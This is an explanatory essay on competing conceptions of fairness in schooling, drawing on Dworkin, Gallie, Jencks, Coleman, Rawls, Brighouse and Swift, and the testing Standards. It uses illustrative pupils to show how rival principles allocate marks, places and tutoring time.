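# Fairness in Education: Competing Conceptions and the Limits of Technical Definitions

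## What it means for a concept to be contested

Fairness in education concerns what schools owe each pupil when they give marks, assign pupils to classes and share out limited support. Almost everyone agrees that schools should do these things fairly, but people disagree about what fairness requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Educational Opportunity* describes the same pattern for a closely related ideal, with wide agreement that children's opportunities ought to be equal and substantial disagreement about what that means. Philosophers, test designers and computer scientists have all tried to define fairness, some of them with formulas.

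An imaginary pupil, Ruth, illustrates the disagreement. She is thirteen and good at mathematics, but she moved to the country two years ago and still reads English slowly. Her end-of-year mathematics exam is full of long worded questions, and she runs out of time and gets 58 out of 100. The advanced mathematics class takes everyone with 60 or more, so she does not get in. The school also has one hour a week of free tutoring left, and must choose between Ruth and Tom, who got 31.

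Two of Ruth's teachers, Mr Price and Mrs Lowe, accept all the same facts. They agree on why she ran out of time, that she would probably cope in the advanced class, and that an hour of tutoring would raise her mark more than Tom's. Price thinks 58 is a fair mark because every pupil had the same paper, the same time and the same marking scheme. Lowe thinks it is unfair because the school wanted to measure Ruth's mathematics, and the mark partly reflects her reading speed. Price would keep Ruth out of the advanced class because she missed the cutoff of 60, which the school announced in advance and other pupils worked to reach. Lowe would let her in because she is likely to do well there. Lowe would give the hour of tutoring to Tom, who is furthest behind, while Price would give it to Ruth, who would gain the most from it.

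### One concept, several conceptions

In a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished a concept from a conception, using fairness as his example. He imagines telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He has examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he never thought of. If one of them later convinces him that something he had thought fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered the case all along. His instruction appeals to the *concept* of fairness. He would have laid down one *conception* of it if he had listed his verdicts on the controversial cases, or told the children to settle hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism.

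On Dworkin's account, a group shares the concept of fairness when its members agree on a stock of standard cases and believe that people can go wrong in a particular way, in how they divide benefits and burdens or give praise and blame. Price and Lowe clearly share it, since both would call it unfair to sell a place in the advanced class or to mark a paper down out of dislike for the family. They disagree about why these cases are unfair. Price thinks somebody bent a rule that ought to bind everyone, while Lowe thinks the result no longer reflects the pupil. Both explanations make selling the place unfair, but they lead to different verdicts in Ruth's case.

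Brun's *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts* explains how the same distinction between concept and conception works in John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls's concept of justice requires that institutions make no *arbitrary* distinctions between persons and strike a *proper* balance between competing claims. A conception then specifies which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Equal opportunity has a similar structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows from Peter Westen an analysis of opportunity as a relation between an agent, a goal and some obstacles, none of them insurmountable. Two pupils have equal opportunity when only relevant obstacles stand in their way. An entrance exam can be a relevant obstacle, and racial discrimination is not, but the definition doesn't settle whether slow reading is a relevant obstacle to a class in advanced mathematics. Because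 the definition leaves such questions open, it is unsurprising that Navin (2017), in *Equality of opportunity*, finds support for the concept across the political spectrum, while critics mostly attack particular conceptions.

Not everyone accepts that rival conceptions share a core. Bosworth argues in *What Even is the Concept / Conception Distinction in Political Philosophy?* that every attempt to find something that unites them backfires, and Brun points to disputes about freedom in which theorists disagree even over the formal structure of the concept. Brun proposes a weaker requirement. People can argue without talking past each other if they start from shared ways of using a word and some shared commitments, and agreement on clear cases, which Price and Lowe have, may be enough.

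### Gallie's conditions

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, identified a group of concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Many other words have arguable cases without causing lasting disputes. Gallie illustrates the idea with an imaginary championship in a game similar to skittles, where nobody counts points and the champions are whoever plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction. Each has supporters who insist that its style is how the game should be played, and there are no official judges to settle the disagreement.

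Gallie gives five conditions that define a contested concept. It must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity. The concept must be "open", meaning that new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it in ways nobody can prescribe beforehand. Finally, its users must know that others apply it differently, at least partly appreciate the others' criteria, and maintain their own use against those other uses.

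Fairness in schooling meets the first four conditions without much difficulty. To call a mark fair is to approve of it. A fair exam needs consistent rules, questions on the right subject and some regard for pupils' circumstances. Price and Lowe each want all of these but rank them differently. And nobody could have said what a fair rule on calculators was before pupils had them.

The fifth condition holds less consistently. Price and Lowe meet it, since each can state the other's case. American policy debate roughly meets it too, since advocates of very different reforms have all claimed the word "equity", according to Bulkley in *Conceptions of Equity*. But Levinson, Geron and Brighouse (2022), in *Conceptions of Educational Equity*, count at least five contrasting current meanings of the word, among them equal outcomes for every child, equal distributions of outcomes across populations,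 and equal resources. In a Crooked Timber blog post, *Conceptions of Equity in Education* (2022), Brighouse adds that people sometimes give contradictory definitions in a single document. Gallie's term does not cover this kind of confusion, because a writer who switches between two definitions is not defending either against the other.

Social justice is one of Gallie's own examples of a contested concept. He thought it had just two rival readings. In one, people get what they merit, and in the other, they co-operate so that everyone who joins in can have a worthwhile life. He noted that parents teach both when they urge a child to excel one day and to work with others the next. Two readings seem too few for schools, because Price appeals to neither when he wants the tutoring to go where it adds most.

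Gallie saw that his five conditions do not distinguish a contested concept from a confused one, where people argue because they are using one word for two different things. So he added two more. First, all users of the concept must acknowledge the authority of an original exemplar, as the teams in his example all model themselves on one admired team. Second, it must be plausible that competition among the users sustains the exemplar's achievement and develops it as well as circumstances allow.

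Fairness in schooling fits less well with Gallie's condition that a contested concept derive from an original exemplar, because there was no original fair school. Gallie accepted democracy on the basis of a loose tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and fairness in schooling could perhaps qualify in the same way. In the United States the obvious candidate for an exemplar is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against racially segregated schools, which required that education be open to all "on equal terms". People still disagree about what those terms are. Whether this disagreement makes schools fairer is an empirical question with no obvious answer, and Gallie himself warned that the harm from such competition might be too great. Schools also have to set their timetables each year, even if the dispute lasts for decades.

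The thesis has wider problems too. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a study of Gallie's claim and its aftermath, Pennanen (2021) finds the original obscure and judges that attempts to make a firm case that such concepts exist have arguably failed. So it would be rash to say that disputes about fair schooling must go on forever. Ruth's case supports the weaker claim that informed people can disagree about fairness for good reasons, and that more facts or better definitions may not end the disagreement.

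### Vagueness, error and "anything goes"

A vague word has no sharp boundary, but a stipulation can usually give it one. "Regular attendance" is vague until a school defines it as 95 per cent. The line of 60 is already sharp, and the teachers still disagree about whether it is fair. Gallie does call his contested concepts "persistently vague", but he means that one proper use gives no sure guide to the next. Dworkin thought it a mistake to call appeals to moral concepts vague, since extra detail would not make them more precise. A term can also be both vague and contested. People dispute equity, and Crooked Timber's *Educational Equity and Educational Equality* (2009) calls it a vague concept that the best authors use knowing that it is vague.

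Plain error is easier to recognise. If someone added up Ruth's marks wrongly, a recount settles the matter. But real disagreements tend to mix errors with differences of principle, and separating them takes some work. *What is fair?*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a nationally representative experiment in which Americans divided educational resources between fictitious students. They gave more to students from low-income backgrounds and students with disabilities, partly because they saw these students as having both a structural disadvantage and potential to improve. Race made no significant difference. Respondents recognised that racial groups differ in advantage but saw no difference in their potential to improve. Gender made no significant difference either, partly because respondents believed that neither boys nor girls have an advantage in school. Evidence could correct that last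 belief, but it could not show whether potential to improve ought to count.

Gallie did not think that any use of a contested concept is as good as any other, and he argued this from the way people change their minds. A wavering supporter of one team sees a rival's performance and switches sides. The performance also matters to those who don't switch, because they now know that their own team must answer it. Suppose Lowe gives Ruth a similar paper with no time limit and she gets 74. An undecided colleague could reasonably come round to Lowe's view. Price might not, but he would now have to explain why speed belongs in a mathematics mark. Dworkin makes a compatible point that telling people to be fair does not leave them free to do as they like, because it sets a standard that they may fail to meet. Gallie does concede that differences of attitude lie behind these disagreements, and that no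 logical justification is available for those attitudes. This is a big concession, because it means that although argument can move some people part of the way, there may be no argument that would persuade Price.

### Is it only a quarrel about a word?

A sceptic could say that the two teachers simply use "fair" for different things. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from disagreement about what a term in it means. He opens with an example from William James, in which a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once the two meanings are separated, there is nothing left to argue about. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*,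 writes that the right thing to do with a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Perhaps Price means "the same rules for everyone" and Lowe means "the mark reflects the mathematics". They could then agree that Ruth's exam was fair in Price's sense and unfair in Lowe's.

Chalmers offers a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. The parties stop using the word, and we see whether they still disagree about something that was part of the original dispute. Without "fair", Price still says that the school should keep Ruth out of the advanced class, and Lowe still says that it should let her in, so their dispute looks real. They might mean different things by "should", and the test can be repeated on that word, but eventually there are no moral words left. Chalmers acknowledges that in a language whose only moral word was "good", banning it could leave people unable to state a real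 moral disagreement. The test does show that some staffroom arguments are only about a word, as when two people agree on every line of the tutoring timetable and differ only over whether to call it "equitable".

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that speakers who mean different things by a word can still genuinely disagree, because they are negotiating, largely without saying so, how best to use it. If a school has promised parents a fair admissions process, whoever decides what "fair" means also decides what the school has promised. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that such negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real dispute about values. That seems right in Ruth's case. The teachers would disagree about her place even if their language had no word for fairness, and their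 dispute over the word is a further disagreement.

### Technical definitions and the words they need

A technical definition of fairness is a rule that takes scores, outcomes and group labels and returns "fair" or "unfair", with no further value judgement. For example, a rule might count a selection as fair if the shares of boys and girls admitted differ by no more than two percentage points. Anyone with a spreadsheet can apply this rule and get the same answer, which makes it appealing when people disagree about what is fair. Statisticians have proposed quite a few such rules.

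In Dworkin's terms, people who adopt a technical definition of fairness lay down a conception. They make value judgements before applying the definition, when they choose which groups to compare, what to equalise and how large a gap to tolerate. The definition also takes no account of anything outside its inputs. If two schools have identical scores, outcomes and labels, it must give the same result for both, even if the low scorers in one had the same teaching as everyone else and those in the other spent half the year without a mathematics teacher. Someone could add teaching as an input, but deciding to include it would be another judgement about what is fair.

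Anyone who wants to use or criticise such rules needs a few exact terms. Suppose 100 pupils sat Ruth's exam, and 40 of them would pass the advanced course if they took it.

| Term | Meaning | In Ruth's school |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The quality a test aims to measure, which nobody can observe directly | Mathematical ability |
| Score | The number the test gives a pupil | Ruth's 58 |
| Target | The outcome that the school uses the score to predict | Passing the advanced course |
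| Threshold | The score at which the decision changes | 60 |
| Base rate | The share of a group that actually has the outcome | 40 in 100 |
| Error: wrongly turned away | Would have passed, but did not get in | 20 pupils |
| Error: wrongly admitted | Got in, then failed | 5 pupils |

The last two rows are simple counts. Suppose 25 pupils reach the threshold of 60 and are admitted, and 20 of them pass while 5 fail. The school has then turned away 20 of the 40 capable pupils. If it lowers the threshold to 55, perhaps 40 get in, of whom 29 pass and 11 fail. The number of capable pupils turned away falls from 20 to 11, but the number admitted who fail rises from 5 to 11. Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other, so the school needs a better score to reduce both. In practice, the school can't count the pupils in the "wrongly turned away" row, because those who never take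 the course never show whether they would have passed it.

Construct and target are easy to confuse. Lowe's complaint about the exam is about the construct, because a score of 58 understates Ruth's ability in mathematics. That score might still predict the target quite well. If the advanced course also sets long, timed word problems, slow reading will hurt her there too.

Textbooks call the two errors false positives and false negatives, but these names are confusing because they depend on what counts as positive. For the advanced class, a positive is a pupil whom the school expects to pass, so if the school turns Ruth away and she would have passed, she is a false negative. Schools also use early-warning systems, software that predicts which students will fail or leave so that staff can intervene, and there a positive is usually a student predicted to fail. If such a system predicts from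 Ruth's 58 that she will fail next year, and she would in fact have passed, she is a false positive. Both predictions were too low, but the first keeps her out of the class, while the second may bring her an hour of tutoring she did not need. Describing each error in words, such as "turned away but would have passed" or "flagged but would have passed anyway", is safer.

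## Rival principles of fair schooling

Price and Lowe had one spare hour of tutoring and two pupils who could use it. The sociologist Christopher Jencks presented a fuller version of this problem in "Whom Must We Treat Equally for Educational Opportunity to Be Equal?", published in the journal *Ethics* in 1988. In his example, a teacher named Ms. Higgins is teaching a class to read. She believes in equal opportunity but doesn't have enough time for everyone, and Jencks describes five principles she could use to divide her time.

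### Ms. Higgins and her hundred minutes

Suppose Ms. Higgins has five pupils and 100 minutes a week to spend with them one at a time. (These pupils and numbers are illustrative and do not come from Jencks.) Ana reads well, works hard and has parents who read with her every night. Ben is behind, has no books at home and makes some effort. Cleo is furthest behind because of an inherited reading disability, although she works as hard as Ana and her parents help her. Dev is average and learns fast when somebody sits with him, but does nothing otherwise. Ella spent two years in a chaotic school, fell behind and has stopped trying.

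| What decides the minutes | Jencks's name | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Ella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: equal time for all | Democratic equality | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Effort | Moralistic justice | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor upbringing or schooling | Weak humane justice | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Any disadvantage, including low natural ability | Strong humane justice | 0 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
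| Greatest total benefit | Utilitarianism | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 20 |

Equal time is easy to carry out and needs no judgement about anyone's character or home. But Ana, whose parents give her a lesson every night, gets as much help as Cleo, who can barely read a page.

*Navigating Educational Opportunity* (2021), the Center for Ethics & Education's teaching guide to Jencks's article, sets out the argument for rewarding effort. Society should reward virtue and punish vice. Trying hard in class is a virtue, so pupils who try should get more of the teacher's time and pupils who don't should get less. Achievement is irrelevant, which is why Cleo does as well as Ana. The guide also includes cases that challenge this argument. Steven has had very poor schooling and tries less and less because he believes he will never catch up. Serena can't stay after school for extra help because she has to catch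 the bus, while Gina, who is better off, can. A teacher who rewarded visible effort would be punishing Steven for his poor schooling and Serena for having to catch the bus.

Weak humane justice assumes that society must give all children an equal chance of meeting the requirements it sets. Children aren't responsible for a bad start, so society should make up for it. Reddy and Ahlberg, in *Navigating Educational Opportunity*, a podcast episode on the article, describe this as an equal lifetime claim on educational resources. On that reading, Ella's claim is limited to roughly the teaching she missed. The principle also assumes that society need only correct disadvantages that come from the environment, and this is its weak point. The guide compares two deaf pupils, Marc, who inherited his deafness, and Pedro, who lost his hearing to an illness in early childhood. They may need exactly the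 same help, yet this assumption seems to give only Pedro a claim to it. Reddy imagines a class in which everyone is poor except one rich pupil, who is far behind the rest. Ahlberg agrees that under weak humane justice the teacher would help the others first, and suggests that anyone who dislikes this result should doubt the principle.

Strong humane justice drops the premise about causes, so Cleo's disability counts as much as Ben's home. But it gives the teacher no clear point at which to stop helping. If the worst reader never catches up, Jencks asks, "what principle can she use to justify not devoting her life to him?" People sometimes call this the bottomless pit problem, and Ahlberg points out that health care has it too. The 40, 30 and 30 minutes in the table avoid it, but those numbers don't follow from the principle. If Ms. Higgins has to stay with whoever is furthest behind until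 that pupil catches up, Cleo gets all 100 minutes every week. Ahlberg mentions some ways to avoid this, such as bringing in an aide or finding one activity that helps several pupils at once, but she doesn't think there is a general answer.

For the last row of the table, suppose 20 minutes a week would raise Dev's score on a reading test by 12 points, Ben's by 10, Ana's by 8, Ella's by 6 and Cleo's by 4, and each further 20 minutes would add half as many points as the 20 before. With equal time, 20 minutes each, the class gains 40 points in total. Ms. Higgins can raise the total to 42, the maximum, by giving all of Cleo's 20 minutes to Dev, who gains 6 more points while Cleo forgoes 4.

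Many people would probably mix these principles. The American respondents in *What is fair?* gave weight both to disadvantage, a humane reason, and to potential to improve, which is closer to a utilitarian one. Philosophers also have reasons to mix them. Brighouse and Swift (2009), in *Educational Equality versus Educational Adequacy*, observe that each of Jencks's interpretations seems to have seriously counterintuitive consequences as the *sole* principle of educational justice. That leaves open whether each might be one principle among several.

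### From equal schools to equal results

Equal time equalizes what a school provides, whereas the humane principles aim to give pupils an equal chance of leaving school able to read. A large American survey had already shifted the focus from provision to results two decades before Jencks wrote. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 required a report on unequal educational opportunities by race, religion and national origin, and the sociologist James Coleman explained its results in a 1966 essay. The survey counted resources such as library books, the age of buildings and teachers' qualifications, and found less inequality in them than people commonly supposed. But it concentrated on what pupils had learned, testing nearly 600,000 children in 4,000 schools.

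Coleman, in *Equal schools or equal students?*, defines the goal with conditional probabilities. Suppose that 60 in 100 children of graduates leave school ready for college, and 20 in 100 children of other parents do:

P(ready | graduate parents) = 0.6

P(ready | other parents) = 0.2

On his account, schools succeed only to the extent that they make these probabilities "less conditional", that is, bring the two numbers closer together. Equal opportunity then requires "equally effective schools", whose influence overcomes differences in where children start.

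American schools failed by this standard. In the early grades, the average scores of Black, Puerto Rican, Mexican American and Native American pupils were between half and one standard deviation below the white average, and by the twelfth grade the gap was more than one. (At a gap of one standard deviation, about 85 per cent of the lower group score below the average of the higher.) Coleman partly blamed the schools for the wider gap. The survey can't really isolate the schools' share, though, because it tested different children in each grade at a single time, and homes and neighbourhoods keep influencing children after they start school. His finding about resources was more damaging to the older idea of equality. Among pupils with similar classmates and teachers, spending per pupil had virtually no relation to achievement. This holds only for the range of spending that existed in 1965,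 and Coleman himself wanted a vast increase.

His standard concerns only social origins. If half the children of graduates and half the children of other parents left school unable to read, the two probabilities would be equal and the standard would be met. It also does not address whether differences in ability within each group are fair.

### Rules, merit and talent

The least demanding position is formal equality, which rules out laws and admission criteria that refer to race, class, sex or religion. The best argument for it is that a state which owes its citizens equal concern can't sort their children by such things. It is also easy to check by reading the rules. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a country could have no discriminatory rules and still leave some children with no education, because a ban on discrimination doesn't provide books or teachers. Schools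 can also stay segregated if they admit children by neighbourhood and the neighbourhoods are segregated. Most philosophers therefore think formal equality is necessary but not enough.

Meritocratic equality goes further and allows no obstacle except merit, which schools usually measure by exams. Price's defence of the cutoff of 60 roughly follows this principle, since places in the advanced class go to whoever has the marks, regardless of money or connections. The main difficulty is that schooling produces merit. The encyclopedia describes an imaginary country whose upper class has handed university places to its friends for generations. When a new government brings in strict selection on exam results, the same families keep winning places, now within the rules, because they can buy the best preparation. Selecting on potential, which sounds fairer, could mean passing over a hard-working applicant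 for someone with more ability who has never used it, and few people would do that. Merit also seems a poor guide for young children. As the political philosopher Michael Walzer noted, a reading teacher's job is to teach children to read, not merely to offer them the chance to learn.

John Rawls tried to fix this with fair equality of opportunity, the principle that people with similar talent and motivation should have roughly equal chances of attaining desirable positions, whatever social class they come from. If Ana and Ben were born with the same aptitude and are equally willing to use it, they should have about the same prospects, so Ben's school has to make up for the missing books. Brighouse and Swift call the school version of this principle "meritocratic" too, but it concerns the talent pupils are born with, not the marks they earn through schooling. Under this principle, the imaginary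 country was unfair because poor children there never got to develop their talents.

One objection is that injustice affects motivation. If girls grow up thinking that engineering isn't for them, few will try, and equal chances for equally motivated people will change very little. Seana Shiffrin replies that schools could hardly provide the training Rawls's principle demands without also combating the stereotypes that dampen ambition. A practical objection is that nobody can measure natural talent well, even after years of schooling, so nobody could tell whether a school system had satisfied the principle.

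Cleo's case raises a deeper objection to Rawls's principle. Debra Satz gives the example of children with cognitive impairments who can't learn without a classroom aide. The principle allows the gap between them and other children to grow, and Richard Arneson asks why they should accept this. Rawls gave fair opportunity priority over raising the incomes of the worst off because competing on fair terms supports self-respect. Arneson answers that people with less talent, who would get little self-respect from such a competition, could reasonably prefer to be better off. Rawls's defenders say that money can't replace access to rewarding positions, though Rawls later conceded that the priority might be less strict than he had thought. Brighouse and Swift reply to Satz that Rawls's principle permits the gap to grow but doesn't require it, so other principles can still direct extra teaching to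 children like Cleo.

### Talent as luck, and the trouble with levelling down

Ben's lack of books at home and Cleo's disability are both undeserved. If Ben's bad luck gives him a claim on the school, it is hard to see why Cleo's doesn't. Brighouse accepts this conclusion in what he calls the radical version of educational equality, which holds that children should have equal prospects for educational achievement regardless of their social background *or* their natural talent. He argues on Crooked Timber that it is unfair to arrange society so that some people's lives go worse through no fault of their own. Because society distributes its goods very unequally and makes education one of the main ways to get them, it is unfair when success in education depends on things children aren't responsible for.

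In a later Crooked Timber post, *More on Equity and Equality in Education* (2009), he adds that the argument would be weak if education gave access only to money, but education also affects who gets interesting work, status, control over daily life, better health and a longer life.

Readers of the first post objected that this uses schools to fix a problem that lies elsewhere. One argued that if the trouble is that people who do badly at school go on to have bad lives, the remedy is to make those lives better, and schools should let children develop in their different ways. Brighouse agreed with another reader that society's rewards are unfair. He replied that head teachers can't change those rewards, but they can improve how well their schools prepare children for the world they will actually enter.

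Brighouse himself gives the standard objection to the radical view in an extreme form. Some children have such low cognitive capacity that no amount of teaching will bring them up to the average, so the only way to make everyone's prospects equal would be to damage the brains of the others. Ms. Higgins could do something milder by refusing to teach Ana and Dev anything until Cleo caught up. Both are examples of levelling down, which closes a gap by making some people worse off and helps nobody, yet would count as an improvement if equality were all that mattered.

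Brighouse and Swift admit that a strictly egalitarian principle supports levelling down. They reply that nobody has to be *only* an egalitarian, and that at least two other principles matter more than educational equality. One gives priority to improving the prospects of people whose lives are likely to go worst, and the other holds that parents and children should be able to have close relationships. These principles and the wrongness of injuring people rule out the horrible cases of levelling down. But they insist that the unfairness remains even when it would be wrong to remove it, and that people should ask why the benefits can't be had without it. Often, they say, the reason is that some people won't give up resources to educate other people's children.

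Prioritarians don't care about the gap itself. They hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it, so they see nothing good in a loss for Ana that helps nobody. In Ms. Higgins's class, suppose that each point Cleo gains counts as much as *w* points gained by anyone else. Cleo's first 20 minutes are then worth 4*w*, and Dev would gain 6 points from them, so she keeps them whenever *w* is above 1.5. She would get all 100 minutes only if *w* were above 48. Priority can therefore avoid the bottomless pit, but somebody has to choose the weight.

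Prioritarianism has difficulty with pupils who are not the worst off. The encyclopedia notes that a prioritarian might give very talented pupils no state education unless teaching them helped the worst off, whereas many people think the state owes these pupils something in their own right. A prioritarian could also accept huge advantages for the top one per cent over those in the middle if the bottom gained a little. The view's implications also depend greatly on whether priority goes to those with the worst education or the worst lives. Brighouse and Swift give priority to those with the worst lives, so they can favour training gifted pupils who will go on to develop things that disabled people need.

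### Positional goods and the adequate education

Levelling down assumes that when one pupil loses, nobody else gains. In education, someone else may gain, because education can be a *positional good*, one whose value to a person depends on how much of it other people have. Suppose two school-leavers with marks of 65 and 85 apply for one apprenticeship, and the employer hires the applicant with the higher mark. The first applicant finds a tutor and reaches 75. The second applicant's family pays for more tutoring, and their child reaches 95. Both now know more, but the first applicant is no more likely to get the job. If the second family had been unable to buy any tutoring and their child had scored 70, the employer would have hired the applicant with 75.

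So holding back the better-off pupil can make someone else better off in absolute terms, not only relative ones. *Priority and Position*, a paper on egalitarianism, concludes that someone has a reason to equalise positional goods even if they care only about how well people's lives go and not about the gaps between them. This is why Brighouse and Swift think there is a qualified case for limiting what well-off families may buy.

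Philosophers dispute how strong that case is. Kotzee (2013), in *Educational Justice, Epistemic Justice, and Leveling Down*, argues that it fails on its own terms and that weighing the two kinds of benefit has distracted Brighouse and Swift from what education's nonpositional benefits alone imply. Freiman, in *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, disputes that limits on private-school spending would help poor pupils, but his argument allows the state to spend far more on those pupils directly. Elizabeth Anderson objects that well-educated people serve others better in demanding jobs, so everyone loses if fewer people become highly educated.

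Part of this dispute is about facts. Brighouse and Swift grant that highly educated people can serve others, but doubt that many will under present conditions. In a society with a strong ethos of public service, and taxes that passed new wealth to the poorest third, extra tutoring for rich children might well benefit everyone. At present, they think, highly educated people are more likely to keep most of what they gain and sometimes make things worse for others, as when wealthy Londoners buy second homes in rural Wales and local people can no longer afford to live there.

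Anderson and Satz would replace equality with adequacy as the standard. An education is adequate when it brings every child up to a specified threshold. Anderson (2007), in *Fair Opportunity in Education*, connects this with a change in American law and politics. In 1973 the Supreme Court found no federal right to education and allowed unequal school funding based on local property taxes. Campaigners then turned to the state courts, where claims for an adequate education have done better than claims for an equal one. Adequacy is also philosophically attractive because it directs attention to what children can do, never requires levelling down, and leaves parents free to do more for their children once everyone has enough.

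Positional goods make an adequacy threshold harder to defend. In the apprenticeship example, suppose 60 is adequate. Both applicants had an adequate education from the start, yet the one with 65 had no chance. Raising the threshold to 70 wouldn't help if the other family could keep buying more education. Wherever employers and universities choose the best candidate and not merely a good one, an applicant's chances depend on the gap between candidates, which a fixed threshold doesn't limit.

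Anderson and Satz have a reply, because they set the threshold at what people need to deal with one another as equals, not at some bare minimum. This is relational equality, the view that equality is mainly about how people stand towards each other and only secondarily about how much each has. (Anderson calls it democratic equality, which is not what Jencks meant by the phrase.) What it takes to sit on a jury or have a fair chance of college depends on what other people know, so the threshold rises when others learn more. Relational equality also applies to the pupils at the top. Anderson argues that future members of an elite need to be able to engage sympathetically with the people they will have power over. Satz emphasises that everyone else should leave school without feeling inferior or deferring to them.

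This kind of adequacy is much more attractive, and it accounts for a complaint that the other positions tend to miss. Children notice when the school across town has better buildings, and may conclude that the state cares less about them, so their complaint isn't only about exam results. The difficulty is that if the threshold has to rise whenever pupils at the top move further ahead, adequacy starts to become a limit on inequality. Weishart (2014) accepts this in the *Stanford Law Review*, arguing that children are owed an education that is "adequately equal and equally adequate", but he rejects equal chances of achievement for every child as infeasible.

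Relational equality can also conflict with fair competition. Satz thinks that integrating schools by race and class is part of what it means for citizens to be equals. Brighouse and Swift also see ordinary egalitarian reasons for it, since well-off parents raise money for their children's schools and children do better alongside classmates who are motivated and well behaved. But they cite a study from Amsterdam in which disadvantaged children of immigrants did *better* academically when concentrated in segregated schools. If that is right, integration there would bring children together as equals and leave some of them less able to compete for jobs. Brighouse and Swift say that the answer is not obvious to them. (Grouping pupils within a school raises similar questions, with its own evidence.)

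### What parents may do

Ana's parents read to her every night, which tends to give children an advantage at school. Few people think that they should stop, or that they must also read to Ben. But as long as families differ, children will arrive at school unequal, and Ms. Higgins cannot fully undo that inequality with any timetable.

Coleman wanted disadvantaged children to start school younger and have longer school days, so that school would replace the home environment as much as possible. Brighouse and Swift consider an extreme version, with school compulsory for all children from early childhood, twelve hours a day and fifty weeks a year. This might come close to equalising the chances of rich and poor, but they would reject it because parents and children would have too little time together to form close relationships. They would reject it even if it were the only way to give every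 child an adequate education.

Brighouse and Swift would protect reading bedtime stories, which is part of a close relationship, but not paying school fees, which doesn't seem to be. Fees matter in the United States. The encyclopedia reports that about 10 per cent of American pupils attend private schools, but nearly 30 per cent or more of new students at some highly selective universities have come from private secondary schools. It also warns that the line between what to protect and what not to can be very hard to draw in practice. Doubtful cases include a mother who teaches her son the violin and a family that moves house to be near a good school. Satz argues more generally that society can't develop every child's potential equally while allowing parents to have different values, careers and places to live. Brighouse and Swift accept that there is a trade-off but give fairness more weight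 than she does.

### How the purpose of schooling changes the answer

People who disagree about these principles often have different purposes of schooling in mind. If the purpose is to prepare pupils for jobs, education is strongly positional, and the case for equality is strongest. Lesley Jacobs has pointed out that the stakes in competing for jobs need not be so high. Unequal schooling does less harm where people who miss out on a good job don't also lose health care and leisure.

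Equal test scores wouldn't guarantee equal job prospects. The encyclopedia cites research in which test achievement accounted for only 20 per cent of schooling's effect on earnings. Much of the rest was apparently due to traits such as persistence and to employers' use of qualifications as a signal. A school system could therefore meet Coleman's standard on reading and mathematics tests, and its rich and poor pupils could still end up in very different careers.

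The case for adequacy, at least in its relational form, is stronger for citizenship than for jobs. Voters and jurors need to understand public questions well enough to take part as equals. It matters less if some understand a good deal more, because they aren't competing for a single position as job applicants are. The gap can't be unlimited, though, since a persuasive few might then dominate everyone else.

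If schooling aims at a flourishing life, one pupil's education rarely makes another's less valuable. One pupil's pleasure in novels doesn't reduce another's, and may increase it if they talk about what they have read. Bringing every pupil up to a threshold, or giving priority to the worst off, therefore seems more sensible here than strict equality. But somebody has to decide what flourishing is, and religious parents may reject a school's view that a good life is one in which people choose their own values.

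The philosopher Eamonn Callan has suggested that one can accept equality for some educational goods and adequacy for others. This fits the differences between the purposes well, but it is hard to apply in a classroom, where the same lesson usually serves all of them. When Cleo learns to read, she can enjoy a story, follow an election and apply for a job, and how well Ana reads matters mainly for the job.

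## When is a test fair?

Most of Jencks's principles require Ms. Higgins to know something about her pupils, such as who reads worst or who would gain most from an hour with her. Schools often use tests to find this out. If a test misleads her, she can follow a fair principle and still give her time to the wrong pupil.

People who call a test fair can mean several things. Some mean that everyone took it under the same conditions, with the same questions and time limit. Test specialists often mean that it is free of measurement bias, so that groups don't score differently for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. Advocates for pupils with disabilities, or for pupils still learning the language of the test, tend to mean that the test is accessible, so that these pupils can show what they know. Pupils whose school never covered half the syllabus may call an exam unfair because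 they had no real chance to learn the content.

Everyone took Ruth's mathematics exam under the same conditions, but she had poor access because she reads English slowly. If other recent arrivals lose marks in the same way, the exam also has measurement bias. Extra time would improve her access, but her conditions would then differ from everyone else's.

### What the professional standards require

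The main professional guide is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations publish jointly and last revised in 2014. *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025) lists the four views of fairness in the *Standards*' fairness chapter: equitable treatment during testing, lack of measurement bias, access to the construct, and valid interpretation of each person's score. These views share the idea that a score should mean the same thing whoever gets it. The chance to learn the content isn't on the list, although the chapter discusses how lacking that chance can make scores misleading.

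On this view, identical conditions are useful only as far as they help scores mean the same thing. They usually do, since nobody could compare two marks if one pupil had an hour and the other had three. But *A "Conditional" Sense of Fairness in Assessment*, an article on testing special populations, points out that "equivalent surface conditions may not provide equivalent evidence about examinees". Ruth and a fluent reader both scored 58 on the same test, but their scores are evidence of different things.

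In June 2024 the associations named a committee to revise the guide (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). The 2014 edition remains current while the committee works.

### Comparing pupils question by question

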